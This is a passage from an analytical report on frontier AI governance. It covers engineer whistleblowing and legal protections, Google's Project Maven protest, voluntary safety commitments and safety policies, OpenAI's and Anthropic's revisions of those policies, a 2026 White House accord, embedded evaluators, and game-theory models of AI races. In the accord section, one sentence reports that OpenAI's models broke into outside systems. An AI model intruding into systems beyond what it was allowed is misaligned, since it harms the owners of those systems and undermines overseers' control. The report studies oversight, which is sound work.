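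When an engineer who recognises the danger leaves, the company may slow down, but it also loses someone who would have argued with management, so it may become less careful. Many of the engineers Widder and colleagues studied chose employers according to their values. If this is common, cautious people will gather at cautious companies, and the company most willing to sell a dangerous capability will end up with the employees least likely to object.

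Money and immigration rules make leaving harder. Engineers told Widder and colleagues about children to support, medical conditions and work visas that could require them to leave the country if they didn't quickly find another job. High pay can also be a constraint. Andrew Duca, who runs a tax software company, told IT Brew (2026) that people on seven-figure pay will "turn [their] head to a lot of things".

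AI companies pay much of that money in shares, which OpenAI once used to discourage criticism. Departing employees who refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, putting nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and The Information reports that the company has since removed the policy.

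Kokotajlo's refusal helped change how OpenAI treated departing employees, though not what it built. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Such agreements matter because outside pressure, which made Meta and X act within weeks, depends on outsiders learning what companies are doing.

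### What protection does the law give?

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. The signatories of the 2024 letter pointed out that this protection did not help them much, because many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. Since January 2026 it has protected certain employees of frontier developers who report a violation of the law itself or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the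 employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports.

But SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who prepares training data and notices something alarming would probably not qualify, and neither would a contractor. Even employees who qualify are protected only for reporting a danger, not for refusing to work on it. California's general labour law does protect refusal, but only if the work would break a law or regulation.

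New York's general labour law is broader. It covers former employees and many contractors, and it protects workers who refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). But most leading American developers have their headquarters in California.

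The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The US Congress has considered nationwide protections for AI workers, but these were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote that month. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws that include whistleblower protections, arguing that reports could expose trade secrets.

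Even with good legal protection, a worker must show why the company acted against them, which can be difficult. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and a colleague with similar concerns might keep quiet either way.

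Companies also have their own reporting procedures. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy on raising concerns, which it says protects employees' right to report problems with safety, the law or company rules. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had earlier criticised the company for sending such reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI against them.

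A written policy does not help employees who don't know about it or don't trust it. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their policies, quotes an unnamed insider who expected to face "subtle, indirect consequences" for filing a formal report, but not to be fired. A few interviews can't show how common that fear is. In June 2026, AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, was still running an anonymous survey of staff at six leading developers about what stops them from speaking up.

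### Google and Project Maven

Employees have more power when they refuse together. In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Many employees learned about the contract only in early 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to cancel it and to promise never to build technology for war, and around a dozen resigned.

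Within about three months, the employees got most of what they had asked for. In June 2018, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. A week later it published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

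The Google employees succeeded where most of the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study failed, partly because Google could replace one programmer but not thousands, and partly because the press was watching. It also helped that such work would have been a small part of Google's business. Leaked emails showed that managers hoped it would bring in up to $250 million a year, when the company's annual revenue was more than $100 billion.

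After Google left Project Maven, other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work. By 2025 the limit on Palantir's Maven contract had risen to about $1.3 billion. The protest by Google's employees changed what Google did, but it did not keep the capability from the Pentagon.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 160 AI professionals about working on Pentagon projects. Nearly 40 percent were neutral and 38 percent were positive. The Pentagon could find other engineers willing to do the work because many saw nothing wrong with it.

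In February 2025, nearly seven years after making its pledge, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Two senior executives cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Google still promises to respect international law and human rights, but under the new principles it weighs a project's benefits against its risks itself. A year later, Google was among the companies that had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military use.

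Google's employees had won a promise they could not enforce. They could protest again, but management was less willing to give way than in 2018, and had fired dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Even so, the limit lasted nearly seven years, which is a long time for a voluntary limit, and Google would probably not have adopted it without the protest.

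### What frontier employees asked for in 2026

In the largest recent collective action by AI employees, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

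The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted to ensure a slowdown would be possible later if it became necessary. Some news coverage missed this distinction, including ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signatories also did not threaten to stop work if the government ignored them.

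The statement is good evidence that people who build frontier models are worried about where their work is leading. Its signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, several founders of Anthropic, and Google's head of AI safety. Their worry supports the premise in the argument from good engineers that developers understand the dangers and do not want to cause harm.

But most of them risked little by signing, because OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. Only 13 people had signed the 2024 letter, which criticised their employers. AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime, so the two numbers are not fully comparable, but employees surely find it easier to sign something their chief executive has also signed.

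The signatories also admitted that good intentions are not enough. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The people expected to restrain AI voluntarily are asking a government for help, so legislators can hardly cite those people's good judgement as a reason to wait.

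Companies still have some power despite the admission. Dario Amodei signed the statement in July and delayed Anthropic's next training run in November, so a chief executive can slow one company for a while, though an ordinary engineer cannot. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

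In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that by late November, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

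Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, some from outside the companies, but did not name them. Readers therefore cannot judge how senior they were, what they had seen, or whether they were typical of thousands of employees. Their anonymity is understandable, given the confidentiality agreements and weak legal protection, but it makes their account harder to check.

In reply, OpenAI pointed to its stricter release requirements, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Employees may have helped bring about these policies through arguments that outsiders never heard. Mills describes people debating whether to stop but does not describe anyone refusing to work, and executives whom some of them distrusted still made the decision.

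## Have companies kept their written safety promises?

Most written safety promises are hard to check because they concern internal practices, such as how a company tests a model before release or how many employees can copy the weights, and outsiders mostly learn about these from the company itself. Google's weapons pledge was an exception, since the company had to change a public web page to drop it. A company can also rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient and then keep the new version, so its record depends partly on which version we hold it to.

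### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first major set of voluntary commitments on AI to the US government. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Officials treated the commitments as a stopgap, writing in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the administration was moving "urgently on regulatory action" and working with companies on steps to take in the meantime. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed a general AI law, so the commitments nominally remain in place more than three years later.

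*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies kept eight commitments. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, partly with outside testers, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining commitments were to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can do, research AI's possible harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

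The July version of the commitments covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then meant models better than GPT-4 or Claude 2. On a strict reading, a company that never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 had no commitments to keep. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

Many of the commitments were too vague to judge whether a company had met them. Wang and colleagues therefore turned phrases from the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, between two and seven for each commitment. The commitment to research harms to society, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company scored one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it met, and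 zero otherwise. Scoring all 16 companies required 480 judgements, all based on evidence from before the end of 2024.

The average score was 53 percent, or about 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, compared with seventeen months for the first seven companies. The top six, which each scored at least 60 percent, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

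The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged only a little over half the available points. This commitment matters a great deal for dangerous capabilities because most safeguards stop working once the weights are stolen.

But security is also where companies have the best excuse for silence, since describing their defences in detail would help a thief. Some of the eleven companies hardly develop models at all and had little to protect. The 17 percent therefore measures how much companies have disclosed about their security, and their actual security may be much better.

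The same caution applies to the whole study. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero may mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without telling anyone. A point can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had deliberately disclosed, not leaks or press reports. The chatbot rules that Reuters exposed in 2025 would not have counted against Meta even if they had leaked in time.

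Even a perfect score would not show that signing the commitments changed what a company did. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence from as far back as the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. OpenAI, for example, had described its outside testing of GPT-4 that March. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The commitments may have worked given time, but the White House had also started with the leading developers, which probably already had the largest safety teams.

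To know whether a commitment had any effect, we would need to know what the company was doing beforehand. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway. The 2023 commitments did not require such a report, and the government created no way to monitor compliance.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has published broader grades in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. These grades reflect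 what the experts think companies should do, so a company that promised little could keep every promise and still get a D. They also don't cover anything the companies did in 2026.

### How a frontier safety policy works

The 2023 commitments were mostly general duties. In a frontier safety policy, a company makes the more specific promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain protections will be in place. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September.

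At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write policies of this kind and publish them by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of the policies, lists only twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty still had not done so ten months after the deadline.

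OpenAI's policy on biological weapons sets *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model would add seriously to the danger. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give real help to someone with only basic training in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

The company then tests its models against the thresholds. Most of the policies specify when, typically during training, before release and again afterwards. The testers also have to draw out the model's full capabilities, because a model that has learned to refuse questions about weapons will seem harmless if they simply ask it, even though an attacker who got past the refusals might get a great deal of help from it.

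Each threshold has its own required protections. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and must keep the weights secure while it develops the model. At the Critical level it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI applied this rule to Astra's hacking ability in September 2026. If a company cannot provide the required protections, most of the policies require it to stop releasing the model, and some require it to stop development too.

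METR compared the twelve policies on nine elements:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight, internal or external | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
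| Testing for the model's full ability | 7 |

Every company gave itself a way to change its policy, but only eight set conditions under which they would stop developing a model. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not.

The promises differ in wording as much as in content. Meta wrote that if it could not reduce a critical risk, "we will stop development". xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". An outsider could catch Meta breaking its promise, but xAI could hardly break its own, because "may" leaves it free not to act. A good record of keeping promises therefore partly reflects how weak the promises were.

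Companies also measure danger against different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a rival releases a dangerous model. Meta instead asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a natural reading, Meta's model may not cross that threshold once a competitor's model can do the same thing.

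In every case the company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, and usually decides what the results mean. Test results are often ambiguous, so a company under commercial pressure can reach a convenient conclusion without anyone lying.

California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

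### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their promises

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, added a clause that says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI explained that such a release would increase the danger in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that danger.

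That reasoning has some force, because a restriction at one company protects fewer people if criminals can already get working attack software from another company's model. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must also first confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

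These conditions are better than nothing, and the duty to announce an adjustment is valuable because outsiders can check it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the others, and being more protective than a rival with no safeguards requires little. The clause also matters to legislators because, since April 2025, OpenAI's required safeguards can depend on the behaviour of the least careful company with a comparable model, and no longer only on what OpenAI's own model can do.

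When OpenAI found in 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, it strengthened its safeguards. The clause, which companies may use but don't have to, therefore does not seem to have loosened OpenAI's conduct in that year's most important case.

Anthropic's change went further. In September 2023, the company said its policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could build them before it could make them safe. Many people considered this the strongest promise any developer had made, because it applied to building a dangerous model as well as selling one. The version of the policy in force in December 2025 still had conditions for halting development.

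On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version, in which it no longer promised to stop on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "unilateral commitments" made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to TIME, the company would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish a roadmap of its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models, and to match or exceed its competitors' efforts.

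Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. It had also found that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements without government help.

These are serious reasons, and Anthropic gave them publicly instead of quietly ignoring the old policy. However, most of them were foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic already had competitors then, and a promise to pause if necessary was always going to be easy to keep until a pause was nearly necessary, and hard to keep after that. Anthropic kept the promise for about two years and five months, never announced a pause under it, and withdrew it as models were becoming much more dangerous. This is weak evidence of how the company would have behaved if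 it had kept the promise and then reached the point where it had to stop.

Anthropic's later conduct was in some ways stricter than its new policy. It withheld Mythos Preview, delayed pretraining, and refused the Pentagon's ultimatum, which came the same day the company dropped its promise to pause.

A company can evidently practise restraint that it is unwilling to promise. The difference matters considerably to the people who depend on that restraint. If Anthropic had broken a written promise to pause, its employees, customers and critics could have cited that promise against it. They can't do so when it ends a voluntary delay that it described in its own words, because ending the delay breaks no promise.

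### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord's title is misleading because "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

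Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, write about a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". This is almost certainly the same agreement under another name, since Duball describes the same meeting with Trump, the same six companies and the same four points.

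The idea came from the industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation Zuckerberg had the week before at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support for it among the other guests before they met Trump. Two of Politico's sources said administration officials also helped shape the text.

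Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Both companies had been among the first seven to sign the 2023 commitments, and both had published frontier safety policies. No Chinese developer took part. The accord covers fewer companies than the 2023 commitments did, though it adds xAI, which had not signed them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four commitments. The companies would control and monitor what their models can do, including in hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor would make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board would receive everyone's reports and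 oversee the arrangement.

At first the accord had no deadlines. On December 3, after a meeting between the companies and a government task force, the White House published the dates that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Commitment | What the companies will do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline | December 31, 2026 |
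| Controls on models | Have minimum internal standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

None of these dates has passed, so nobody can yet say whether the companies have kept the accord. The commitments are also easier to meet than they may sound. A company can hire an auditor in December and receive the first report years later because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company writes its own standards, so it can meet the January deadline with very low ones. The companies have promised only to aim for a board committee meeting.

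Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the companies face no penalty if they ignore it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that he wanted about ten people to oversee the whole enterprise. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, now chairs the task force that deals with the companies. This gives the government an official who can ask whether the companies have met a deadline, which the 2023 commitments did not, but no power to act if they have missed it.

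Two signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called the accord "a start", and Amodei told reporters that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion". The text states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks, who did not sign the accord, took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. A voluntary agreement can delay a law if enough legislators see it as Sacks does. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Biden's officials had described the 2023 commitments in much the same way.

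Based on their study, Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and checkable by the public. The new accord is hardly precise, since companies can interpret "robust internal controls" almost as they like. It fits its signatories fairly well, because five of the six develop frontier models, though Nvidia mainly sells chips.

Under the accord, an outside auditor can examine weight security and other practices that Wang and colleagues could not see. But the auditor reports to the board, and none of the four commitments Mascellino describes requires a company to publish the findings, so the public may learn from the accord only that an audit took place.

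Internal reports may not be enough to make executives act on safety warnings. On the day of the signing, Basu writes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Duball adds that, according to emails the newspaper had seen, executives had pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If this account is right, OpenAI's staff had already noticed the problem and said so. The accord's internal teams would help in such a case only if executives had to act on the teams' warnings. A board committee that received the same warnings could make executives act, provided its members were independent enough to overrule the chief executive before an important launch.

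Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the accord's approach cannot work. Duball quotes him arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the accord is in many ways a positive step, although it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. These views are partly compatible, because an accord can improve on what companies did before and still be too weak to replace a law.

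### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Embedded evaluators address the problem of self-reporting more directly than an audit that only the board reads. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay proposed that such teams should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators in during October and November, on somewhat different terms.

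Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes an arrangement that gives six METR staff members access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. The company compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Other outside evaluators see less of the company and have less freedom to publish.

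In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines a subject it has agreed with OpenAI. They can publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six staff from METR | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
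| What they may see | Much of what an employee can | What falls within each agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI may ask for a delay |
| Redactions | Narrow ones | Confidential information |

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a company cut short its tests of a model's hacking ability to meet a launch date. An employee who discovered this would have to worry about confidentiality agreements and dismissal. An evaluator at Anthropic could publish the finding, and Anthropic could remove only narrow details. An assessor at OpenAI could also publish it if such testing fell within the agreed scope. A delay at OpenAI might matter more than a redaction, because customers who read the report a month after launch would already be using the model.

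Evaluators of this kind could settle many questions that public documents cannot. They could see whether a company that says nothing about weight security is discreet or careless, check whether it applied its frontier safety policy as written, and learn about models it uses only internally. They could also judge much better whether Anthropic's pretraining delay held anything back, because they might know what the company had planned to do in those weeks.

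The evaluators still depend on the company they are assessing. The company invited them in and agreed to the terms, and an evaluator may worry about losing access if it publishes something damaging. Six people also cannot follow the work of thousands, so they have to choose what to look at and may rely on employees to guide them. METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies, so it may also be inclined to think that they work. Its findings still have value, but they will be most convincing when they embarrass the company.

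Even an accurate report does not make a company act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants common standards of measurement, ways to tell outsiders when a model fails a check, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. Without these, she warned, evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". A company whose model fails an embedded evaluator's test today may suffer bad publicity, but it can still release the model.

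The companies have supported proposals that would go somewhat further. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a US-led standards body for frontier models, and by September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing one that would test models before release. Musk wanted the leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models. Rivals would test strictly, but they would also have a motive to find fault, and few companies would want to show a competitor an unreleased product.

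OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators. The requirement would matter most at companies that have not invited any. The October and November arrangements give outsiders a view of Anthropic and OpenAI, which already scored highest in the independent gradings, but not of the developers that scored lowest.

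## Why does competition weaken restraint?

A company may want to hold back a dangerous capability and still release it because it expects a rival to release it anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic pointed to its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's safety policy lets it loosen some requirements if a rival releases a risky model first. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, shows how reacting to rivals in this way can leave every company worse off.

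### A game for two companies

Suppose two equal companies, A and B, have each built a model with the same dangerous capability. Each decides once, without talking to the other, whether to hold the model back or release it. The numbers measure how well each company does, with A's result first.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

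If developer B holds back, developer A gets a payoff of 3 for holding back and 4 for releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 for holding back and 1 for releasing. A does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is called a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July.

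A gains a point by releasing even if it is certain that B will hold back, so this can happen without either company distrusting the other.

A large enough penalty for releasing reverses the result. With a penalty of 2, a company that releases alone gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. If both release, each gets −1, less than the 0 it would get by holding back alone. Both companies therefore hold back. Without the penalty, releasing gains a company exactly 1 point whatever the other does, so holding back becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds 1. Neither company incurs the penalty, and each gets 3 instead of 1, so a company can have an honest reason to ask for a law that would penalize it for releasing.

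The penalty could be a fine, damages in court, the loss of customers or employees, or a government order to withdraw the model. If one point is worth $1 billion, the $3 million fine for a repeat violation of New York's RAISE Act would be 0.003 points. The Act also doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model. Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety would be 18 points, but a company that saw only a 5 percent chance of paying that much would count it as 0.9 points and would still release the model.

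The result also depends on the companies playing only once. If they expect to play again, each can threaten to answer a release by releasing everything from then on. Suppose each round has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, so the game lasts two rounds on average. If both companies always hold back, each can expect 6 points. A company that releases in the first round gets 4 points then and can expect only 1 more afterwards. With these payoffs, the threat deters a release whenever the chance of another round is above one in three, provided each company can see what the other has done.

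It also matters that the companies are evenly matched, because a company far ahead of its rival loses little by waiting if the rival has nothing comparable to release. Letting the companies talk helps only if they will deal with each other again or if someone can enforce their agreement. Otherwise, even if B promises to hold back and A believes the promise, A still gets a payoff of 4 by releasing.

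### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a race in which several unequal teams choose how careful to be. They were writing about the first very powerful AI, and assumed that only the winner's precautions matter. Their model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, its skill at building AI, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
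- *µ* (the Greek letter mu) measures how much skill matters. When it is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- *s* is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is its capability *c* minus its precautions *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with capability 0.7 and precautions of 0.5 scores 0.2. A less skilled team with capability 0.5 and precautions of 0.2 scores 0.3, so it wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

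Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. It values a successful AI of its own at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, so winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore

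1 − µ/(*en*),

or zero if µ is at least as large as *en*.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, and a team with capability *x* chooses precautions of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The weakest teams therefore take the fewest precautions. In the third case, every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team always wins, and its precautions equal its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1. If it took more precautions than that, the second team would benefit from cutting its own to overtake it.

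With µ set to 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged, and adding teams usually does the same. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

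"Racing to the Precipice", which models a race to build AI, finds that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Teams that know they are weak gamble to catch up, and leaders who know that a rival is close take fewer precautions. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how much they mind a rival winning and how much capability matters, relative to risk-taking, in deciding the winner. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release models, and independent testers rank the results, so the industry in 2026 resembles the case where teams know everyone's capability, at least for released models.

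Nobody knows the true values of µ and *e*, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also covers a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and several sell similar ones. And it treats precautions only as a handicap, although customers may pay more for a safe product.

### When can rivals cooperate?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think that one-round games make the problem look too hopeless, because real companies meet repeatedly and can build trust. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, each of which corresponds to a number in the two-company game:

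- High trust: each company thinks the other will probably hold back.
- Shared upside: both gain more when both hold back (the 3 rises).
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it holds back alone (the 0 rises).
- Low advantage: a company gains less by releasing alone (the 4 falls).
- Shared downside: both do worse if both release (the 1 falls).

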